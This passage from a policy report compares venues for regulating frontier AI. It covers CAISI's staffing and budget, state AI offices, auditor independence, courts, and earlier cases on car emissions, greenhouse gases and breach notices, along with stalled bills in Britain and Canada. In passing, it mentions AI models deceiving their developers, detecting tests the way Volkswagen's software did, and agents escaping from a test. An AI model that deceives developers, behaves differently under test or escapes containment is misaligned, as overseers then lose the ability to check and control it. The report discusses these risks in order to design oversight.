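Most courts assign cases without regard to a judge's technical background. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright studied antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006 to test whether economics training helps judges (*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, 2011). Parties were more likely to appeal decisions that involved complex economic evidence. They were less likely to appeal decisions by judges who had taken a basic economics course, but the course seemed to help only in simpler cases.

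Baye and Wright mainly measured appeals, which are an imperfect sign of error because parties also appeal when a lot of money is at stake. Judges chose whether to take the course, so those who did may have differed in other ways. If the result carries over to AI, a short course might help a judge decide whether a developer skipped a test it had promised, but not whether the test was well designed.

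Training can also change which side wins. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied the best-known economics course for judges in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022). Corporate donors helped pay for the course, and about 40 percent of federal judges had attended it by 1990. Judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often in economic cases after attending. If frontier developers paid for a course on AI, it would raise the concern that the course might make judges more likely to rule against AI regulators.

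Experience as a judge may not help much either. In *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008), David Schwartz found no evidence that trial judges who had interpreted more patents were reversed less often. Mark Lemley and Shawn Miller found in 2016 that trial judges were reversed less often after sitting temporarily on the appeals court that hears patent cases. They thought the more likely reason was that appeals judges were reluctant to reverse someone they knew. Reversal rates measure how often higher courts disagree with a judge, and those courts may be no better informed about the technology.

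### CAISI and the NSA

By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is small for its task. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a loan from a government technology fund brings the total to about $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants to expand the center. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for at most 43, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The British government's equivalent receives about eight times the center's annual appropriation, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

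| Estimate or proposal for CAISI | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Funding in fiscal year 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill that would put the center into law | $20 million |
| Basic testing of the main risks, as IFP estimates it | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| All the tasks the administration has assigned, as IFP estimates them | $84 million |
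| Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million |

A larger version with its own high-security computing would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. This estimate and IFP's both come from groups that favour expansion, but even IFP's minimum is well above what the center has now.

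The House science committee unanimously approved the $20 million bill in June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered the $100 million amendment, then withdrew it. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. A House procedural rule kept the bill from going above $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The $20 million would also depend on a separate spending bill.

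CAISI has a capable technical staff for its size. Transformer describes the staff as among the strongest in Washington and notes that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, is head of AI safety. But they have had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's June letter took it offline, yet the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

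Political turnover has weakened the center further. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House, and in November ABC News said staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Closer ties could bring the center more money and attention, as some supporters hope, but they also make it easier for politicians to suppress an awkward finding.

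The NSA almost certainly has far more people who understand cyberattacks, but its staff numbers and budget are classified. The June order on frontier models gives no figures for the agency's testing work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources the benchmark will need. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The title suggests that the agency does not yet have the access it wants.

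### State offices and purchasing staff

New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who led compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. His background suits an office that will register companies and check their paperwork. The office will also need people who can test models to judge a developer's quarterly risk assessments or to use its power to write rules.

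New York's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a former special counsel for economic justice will lead it and that hiring has begun. Large frontier developers must pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, so the new office should depend less on the annual state budget than CAISI does on Congress. A developer also can't threaten to withdraw these compulsory payments after an unwelcome finding.

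California assigned AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The office also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so its staff can assess a break-in, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes different expertise. The attorney general's department has several thousand employees and can hire outside experts for a large case, as it might for its suit against OpenAI. This lets it investigate one company after an incident, but not regularly inspect the whole industry.

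The Illinois Emergency Management Agency also monitors the state's nuclear power plants, so its staff know how to inspect a complicated and dangerous technology. But nuclear inspectors work from detailed standards that took decades to develop, and frontier AI has no equivalent. Illinois's audits from 2028 will supply some of the missing knowledge.

Federal contracting offices have plenty of staff but few AI specialists. The government employs roughly 40,000 contracting specialists, trained mainly in purchasing rules. A 2022 law requires the White House budget office to provide them with AI training. This may help them ask suppliers better questions, but it will not enable them to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

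### How developers compare

Published counts of developers' safety staff are hard to compare with government counts because companies define safety work differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's long-term safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. The count is old and left out many people working on security, testing and everyday safeguards. Still, it suggests that a few dozen good people are enough for serious research if they have access to the models.

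Government experts lack the access that a developer's own staff have. Those staff can study a model throughout training, read its internal logs and repeat an experiment on thousands of chips. CAISI sees what a company agrees to show it, and state offices mostly see documents.

Pay is another obstacle. The highest ordinary federal salary for a technical expert in Washington is about $195,000, according to IFP, though special hiring authorities allow more for senior researchers. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would oversee its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. The salary gap may be smaller for ordinary researchers, since that was a leadership job, but shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary.

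### Borrowing expertise

An office that cannot hire enough experts can rely on outsiders, but many people who understand frontier models work for developers, hope to, or need a developer's permission to examine its models. The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

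Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The ban on other financial interests in the developer helps, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. State officials could assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fees themselves if the legislature changed the law. AI audits are also harder to check than the factory audits in Gujarat, where anyone with the right instrument could repeat the measurements.

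Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill would have CAISI license and oversee independent organisations that audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, according to Transformer. Licensing would give auditors some reason to protect their reputation with the government as well as with their clients. It would also give CAISI a large new job when it already has too few staff.

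Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are a more independent source of expertise. The Federation of American Scientists recommends them partly because their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. The centres already have secure facilities and experience with defence agencies. However, a centre that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may be reluctant to contradict it.

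Regulators can borrow expertise even more directly by letting a company's own employees act for them. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX. Two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some of these employees knew of safety problems and did not tell the agency. The state frontier laws also rely on developers to assess their own models, but without the detailed standards that aviation regulators had.

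Expert panels cost little and can improve a bill before it passes, but legislators can ignore their advice. The panel that Newsom convened recommended outside checks even though one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had founded an AI company and opposed SB 1047.

Technical standards give officials something ready-made to write into a law or contract, but the companies that can spare staff to draft them have the most influence. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government and says it will help industry develop voluntary standards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that CAISI worked with the company Scale AI in October on a test of chemistry risks. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale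 AI in 2025. The test could still be a good one, and other experts can check a published test, but the government should have its own staff who can do so.

**Experts in court.** Each side normally hires its own experts, so the judge hears opposing accounts from people the parties pay. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert but seldom do. Of the trial judges surveyed for a 1993 Federal Judicial Center study, 80 percent had never appointed one. A court can also use experts to supervise a company after a case ends. The 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft created a three-member technical committee with access to the company's source code. Microsoft paid the committee but chose only one member, the governments that had sued chose another, and those two members chose the third. A judgment against OpenAI could create a similar committee to inspect its test environments.

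States could avoid much duplicate work if they saw the results of federal tests. Those results are currently unpublished or classified, and most state officials have no security clearance. If its agreement with the developer allowed it, a federal agency could still send a state an unclassified summary, for example that a model had exceeded a certain danger level.

States may find it easier to share with one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange developers' confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The idea is practical because New York's AI office belongs to the state's financial regulator. It would let one state's experts help the others, but it would not supply expertise that no state has.

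### Ranking the venues

Writing a technical rule depends mostly on knowledge, but verifying compliance also depends on the power to obtain evidence a company would prefer to keep private, so the two rankings differ. Both rankings assess what each venue could do with its present staff and powers, whether or not it has legal authority to impose a general rule.

| Venue | Writing a technical rule | Verifying compliance |
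|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 1st | 2nd |
| State legislatures and the offices they create | 2nd | 3rd |
| Purchasing offices | 3rd | 4th |
| Courts | 4th | 1st |

Federal agencies are best equipped to write rules because the NSA and CAISI have tested frontier models themselves and can revise their tests without waiting for a legislature. The states are a distant second. California and New York have well-staffed legislatures, and New York's office can write rules, but their laws left the difficult technical choices to developers. Purchasing offices can adopt a good existing standard, as they did in cybersecurity, but GSA's attempt to require neutral models suggests that they struggle to write their own. Judges know the least about the technology and can set terms only for the companies in their cases.

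Courts are the best venue for verification because they can order a company to hand over records, make employees testify under oath and appoint experts at the company's expense. But these powers apply only to companies that someone has sued, and they may take years to produce results. Federal agencies would be better for routine checks on every major developer if they could compel access.

State offices rank third because they receive reports that developers write themselves and have few staff to question those reports. Illinois's audits could move that state above the federal agencies in 2028 if the auditors prove independent. Purchasing offices can test what they buy and stop using it, but they rank last because they have a poor record of checking contractors' security and usually see only the finished product. Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act make up for this only when a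 company has broken a clear promise in its contract.

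## Other stalled bills in the United States, Britain and Canada

The state frontier AI laws are too new to show what usually happens after a national legislature stalls. The United States has a much longer record on car emissions, greenhouse gases and data breaches. Britain and Canada have each promised a law on AI and not passed one.

| Case | Who acted | How technical the rule was | How long it held | Did the national legislature follow? |
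|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California, then states that copied it | Numerical limits, checked in a state laboratory | Since 1966, though Congress cancelled three permissions in 2025 | Yes, several times |
| Greenhouse gases, federal | Supreme Court, then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Detailed limits for cars and power plants | Car limits lasted about 14 years; the main power-plant rule never took effect | Only with subsidies |
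| Greenhouse gases, state | Northeastern states and California | Caps on measured emissions | Since 2009 and 2013 | No |
| Data-breach notices | California, then every other state | A short definition and a duty to notify | Since 2003 | Only for some industries |
| Frontier AI in Britain | A government testing institute | Advanced tests but no binding rule | Since 2023 | Not by December 2026 |
| AI in Canada | No venue set a frontier safety requirement | The bill left its main terms to later regulations | It never became law | With a narrower bill on online safety |

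### Car emissions

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. California adopted the country's first limits on tailpipe emissions in 1966, and other states began to consider their own. Carmakers had resisted federal regulation but now wanted it. E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that the industry turned to Congress to avoid a different rule in every state.

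Congress provided that protection in 1967, with one exception. States may not set emission standards for new cars unless they had adopted some before March 30, 1966, and only California had. California needs a federal waiver for each new set of standards, but the EPA can refuse only on three grounds, one of which is that the state has no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" to justify them. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers never face more than two sets of rules. By 2025, seventeen states had copied at least some of the standards.

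Congress followed California more than once. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments raised national standards to California's level and again let California set stricter ones. He called this upward pull the "California effect".

The arrangement worked partly because the California Air Resources Board, which sets the standards, has its own technical staff and laboratories. In 2014, university researchers found that Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in official tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a fix, but the board's engineers retested the cars and found that it did not work. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected official tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. A regulator that only read the company's reports would have missed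 this. The episode is also a warning for AI, because some models can detect tests.

The waiver's weakness is that it depends on the federal government. President Bush's EPA refused one for greenhouse gases in 2008, and President Obama's granted it in 2009. President Trump's EPA withdrew California's authority over those emissions in 2019, and President Biden's restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn agency rules. The Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had concluded that waivers were not rules. The Senate cancelled the petrol car waiver anyway, by 51 votes to 44, which would not have been enough to end a filibuster.

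In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, one of them from 2009. California sued, and on September 2 federal judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to undo the submission. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that lawmakers had been preparing to vote that month. Mindock (2026) reported in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress* that Howell found California likely to win its argument that the EPA had relabelled orders as rules. The ruling is preliminary, and California's separate challenge to the 2025 votes was still pending. The Democratic majorities that take office in January are unlikely to cancel more waivers, but they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to restore the three Congress cancelled.

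The waiver system lasted more than 57 years before Congress damaged it, which is a good record for any safety rule. Its protection in the Senate depended on a procedural distinction that a determined majority could ignore. A federal AI law could copy the system by preempting the states but letting California or New York set stricter duties. That would be better for those states than full preemption, but it would also give every new administration a say over state AI laws that now need no federal permission.

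### Greenhouse gases

In 1999 campaigners petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and when the agency refused, Massachusetts and other states sued. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA then had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare. In December 2009 it found that they do, and this "endangerment finding" legally obliged it to regulate emissions from new cars.

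Many members of Congress preferred a new statute to regulation under the 1970 Clean Air Act. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill that would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a vote, although Democrats held 59 seats. The threat of EPA regulation was not enough to produce a deal. Congress eventually passed large clean energy subsidies through budget reconciliation in 2022, and a later Congress cut many of them back in 2025.

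The EPA regulated cars more successfully than power plants. Its limits on cars' greenhouse gases applied from the 2012 model year, and successive administrations tightened, loosened and tightened them again. The more ambitious Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, partly by moving generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before any court had ruled on its legality, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. *West Virginia v. EPA*, the 2022 decision that limits what agencies can do under old statutes, ruled out another plan of this kind.

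Power plants still met the 32 percent target by 2019, mostly because gas and renewable energy had become cheap. The plan never took effect, so judging it by emissions alone would wrongly make it look like a success.

In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas limits on cars. The first legal challenge reached the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, according to Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. Menton, a critic of climate regulation, suspects the court of delaying until a Democratic president might take office in 2029. On July 29 about 20 states and their allies asked for a pause, arguing that the EPA had changed its analysis after the public could comment on it, according to Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. Whatever the states' motive, the timing matters because a new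 administration could reverse the repeal if the case is still open in 2029. If the Supreme Court rules that the Clean Air Act does not cover these emissions, no future EPA can restore the limits without Congress. The administration may also be waiting on the courts. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported in August that its next rollback had slowed.

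State programmes have been steadier. In 2009 ten northeastern and mid-Atlantic states began the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which makes power plants buy a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule is technical but easy to check, because large plants already had instruments in their chimneys that measured emissions continuously. The states can also revise the rule, and they lowered the cap by 45 percent starting in 2014, after emissions had fallen far below it.

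Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated in *Why Have Greenhouse Emissions in RGGI States Declined?* (2015) that the region's emissions would have been 24 percent higher without the programme. They had to separate its effect from those of the recession and cheap gas, so the figure depends on their model. Some emissions also probably moved to neighbouring states, where Harrison Fell and Maniloff found in 2018 that power plants generated more electricity as plants inside the programme generated less.

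Membership in the programme has changed with control of state governments. New Jersey left under a Republican governor at the end of 2011 and returned under a Democrat in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021 and left after 2023. Pennsylvania adopted a rule to join, but its courts blocked the rule and its legislature repealed it in 2025. The programme survived each departure because the remaining states could run it on their own. California's own permit market began in 2013. A federal lawsuit against its link with Quebec failed in 2020, and in 2025 the state legislature extended the market to 2045.

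### Data-breach notices

In 2002 intruders broke into a California state computer centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including legislators. Within months, California passed the first law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their data. It took effect in July 2003.

Few people outside California noticed the law until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to criminals. Attorneys general in other states asked about their own residents, and the company then notified some 110,000 more people. More than 20 states passed similar laws within a year or so, and Alabama became the last of the fifty states to pass one in 2018.

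Congress considered a general data breach law many times and never passed one, though in 2009 it required notification when health records were breached. Preemption was one of the main obstacles. Companies wanted a single federal standard to replace the state laws, and in 2015 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories urged Congress not to override those laws. Safety groups took the same position in 2026 on Obernolte and Trahan's draft AI bill.

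The California law was short and required little technical judgement. A company had to notify people if an intruder obtained their name together with an unencrypted identifier such as a Social Security number, and two inspectors could easily agree on whether that had happened. The exemption for encrypted data also gave companies a reason to encrypt without officials telling them how.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti measured the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They compared changes in identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. Adoption reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the thefts whose origin was known, so the laws prevented roughly 2 percent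 of all identity theft.

This is one of the few good estimates of what a disclosure law achieves, and the effect is small. The estimate could be too low. Companies that suffered a large breach often notified customers in every state, as ChoicePoint did, so people in the comparison states also benefited. A notice may also prompt victims to report a theft they would otherwise have missed. But an earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect, which suggests that the result depends on the period studied.

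The frontier AI laws are probably less able to work this way. A person who learns of a breach can cancel a card or freeze their credit, but nobody can do much with an anonymised yearly summary of AI incidents. The laws' main effect would have to come from developers' fear of embarrassment or penalties, or from officials who act on the reports.

### Britain's testing institute

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a majority of more than 170 seats that July. By early December 2026, neither Keir Starmer's government nor its successor under Andy Burnham had introduced a bill to do this. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration.

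Britain does have a highly regarded body to test models, the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has over a hundred technical experts. In October its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

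The institute has no power to demand any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when it disagrees with the institute about a risk. The committee listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of any power to halt a release and of any duty to report incidents. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party.

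California's SB 53 at least partly fills two of those ten gaps by requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers, and Illinois's audits will address a third gap from 2028. The American state and federal governments have thus together put more legal duties on frontier developers than the British government has, even though Congress is gridlocked and the British government has a large majority.

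Britain's AI Security Institute may have more political influence than CAISI, which the Trump administration stopped from publishing its assessments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter to him on growing AI risks, and it did so on November 30 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He also set up and chairs a cabinet committee on AI. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office only asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation.

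Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). More than 70 members of both houses backed a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

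Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the technology lawyer John Buyers said this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. The argument also doesn't apply to models trained abroad, which are the ones that matter most to British users. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

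The minister's argument about enforcement is better. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors. Britain set up its expert body, the institute, before passing a law, so a future statute would have people ready to apply it. American states have mostly passed laws first. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, and the institute has no similar right.

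Britain may get a partial AI safety law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government said in November that the bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and that its rules would extend to data centres. These duties fall mainly on the organisations that are attacked, so a developer whose AI agents escaped from a test might not have to report it. In October the government said it would explore how the bill and related rules could cover serious AI incidents and near misses. That would be quicker than passing a new frontier AI bill, but the government had not published a text for such a duty.

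### Canada's AI and Data Act

Canada started earlier than Britain and got further. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which mainly concerned privacy. The act would have regulated AI systems used in commerce, according to Fasken (2025). The original text put most duties on "high-impact" systems but left the definition to later regulations, so members of Parliament could not tell which companies they were voting to regulate. Critics also objected that the government had hardly consulted industry or civil society before introducing the act, according to Mondaq. Ministers proposed extensive amendments in 2023, including duties for general-purpose models.

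Gowling WLG notes that a committee was still going through the bill clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025. Prorogation ends a session and kills every government bill that has not passed. Blakes (2025) explains that to revive one, a government normally has to start again with three readings in each chamber. Trudeau was resigning, and the House of Commons had spent most of the autumn on an unrelated dispute over government documents. The act therefore died mainly because the government ran out of time, although a clearer and less contested bill might have passed in the two and a half years before prorogation.

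Prime Minister Mark Carney's government did not bring it back. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and covers AI chatbots as well as social media (Government of Canada (2026)). This is the third federal attempt at an online safety law since 2021. The two earlier bills died when a session or a parliament ended. One reason the government gives for the new bill is that voluntary action by companies has not kept pace with the harm (Government of Canada (2026)). It has not applied that reasoning to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

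When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading on AI safety, AI minister Evan Solomon pointed to the chatbot rules and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). In November Canada joined an international declaration on AI safety, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* treats as unenforceable. Bengio's research may prove valuable, but neither it nor the declaration imposes duties on developers.

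The provinces could have acted in the meantime, since they have broad powers over business within their borders. Quebec requires companies to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated, and Ontario has passed a law on public bodies' use of AI. But no province appears to have followed California in passing a law on frontier developers.

### Why stalling differs in a parliamentary system

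A British government with a majority controls most of the Commons' time and can usually win the votes. The House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year. Because the governing party is the only veto player, the gridlock interval shrinks to the policy that party prefers. When a promised bill does not appear, it is usually because ministers have not decided to introduce it. Sobel's supporters and the Commons committee can embarrass the government, but they cannot force it to find time for a bill.

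The British delay is therefore a weak example of gridlock in the American sense. It could also end much faster, because a statute could pass within a year if the prime minister changed their mind, whereas a new US president would still need the votes of 60 senators.

Canada in 2022–25 was closer to the American pattern. Trudeau's Liberals had no majority, so they needed another party's support to pass each bill, and unfinished bills died at the end of a session, much as they do at the end of a Congress. But the government still chose which bills to move quickly, and it never made C-27 a priority.

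Concentrated power also makes laws easier to undo. Canada's charge on consumer fuels began in 2019 under a federal statute and survived two elections and a Supreme Court challenge. In March 2025 Carney, whose own party had introduced the charge, cut the rate to zero on his first day as prime minister. He could do this because the statute let the cabinet set the rate by regulation. If an AI statute let ministers set its main duties by regulation, they could remove those duties as easily as update them.

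British campaigners have few alternatives to Parliament. Scotland and Wales don't have the powers that an American state has over a national technology market. Courts can hear injury claims, but they cannot pass the missing statute. In practice, Britain has relied instead on a well-funded expert body inside the government, which is quicker to set up than a law is to pass but depends on the companies' consent.

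### How far the cases apply to frontier AI

Cars are the closest match to frontier AI in one respect, because a few large companies sell a national product that is expensive to vary. Carmakers could still build separate versions for California and the rest of the country, and for years they did. A frontier developer cannot easily train or secure a model differently for each state, so giving other states the right to copy a rule matters less for AI.

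Carmakers went to Congress because two sets of emission limits meant building two kinds of engine. AI companies may have less reason to do so, because the present frontier laws mostly require paperwork. Companies have handled the paperwork from fifty different breach laws for more than 20 years. This comparison suggests that the frontier laws are more likely to spread or stay in place than to lead Congress to pass a national law. Audits with different standards, or limits on release, would create costs more like those of building a second engine.

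Officials can also check compliance with the older emissions rules more easily than with AI safety rules. California's engineers could buy a Volkswagen and drive it, and a sensor in a chimney measures carbon dioxide whoever owns the plant. An official can buy access to a released model, but the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened inside companies during tests. There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's danger. A state AI office with its own testers would still need a legal right of access to companies' internal tests before it could check models as the air board checked cars.

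The location of AI developers limits Britain and Canada more than it limits California. The Commons committee notes that most of the companies that develop the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain can regulate what these companies sell in Britain, and Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. But a developer could tolerate the lost sales from withholding a model from a market of Britain's size. California is a large market and home to several leading developers.

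The older cases also moved slowly. Data breach laws took 15 years to reach every state, and the 1999 greenhouse gas petition led to its first binding limits on cars 13 years later. Smog and identity theft built up gradually, so a late rule could still prevent most of the future harm, but a frontier model can gain a dangerous ability in a single release.

### How the choice of cases may mislead

Car emissions and breach notices are famous because another venue filled the gap. Stalled issues on which no other venue produced a secure rule, such as immigration, are less memorable examples. The Senate blocked a major immigration reform in 2007, and Arizona passed its own enforcement law in 2010. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down three of the four provisions before it because federal law already covered the subject. Ten days before that ruling, President Obama had announced a programme, by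 executive action, to protect people who had arrived as children. It has been in litigation for much of the time since.

California also leads in three of the American examples, so they make state action look more dependable than it is. A state with a smaller market, a part-time legislature or no technical staff could not have run the car programme. Governments could also measure smog, stolen identities and rising temperatures when they acted, whereas the catastrophes that frontier AI laws aim to prevent have not happened.

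How secure an arrangement looks also depends on when it is assessed. In 2024, the California waiver would have looked like one of the most secure arrangements in American environmental law. The northeastern permit market looked fragile when New Jersey left, but it has now outlasted two federal attempts to regulate power plants. A fairer comparison would start with a list of stalled bills chosen without knowing what followed, and trace every venue's response over the same number of years.
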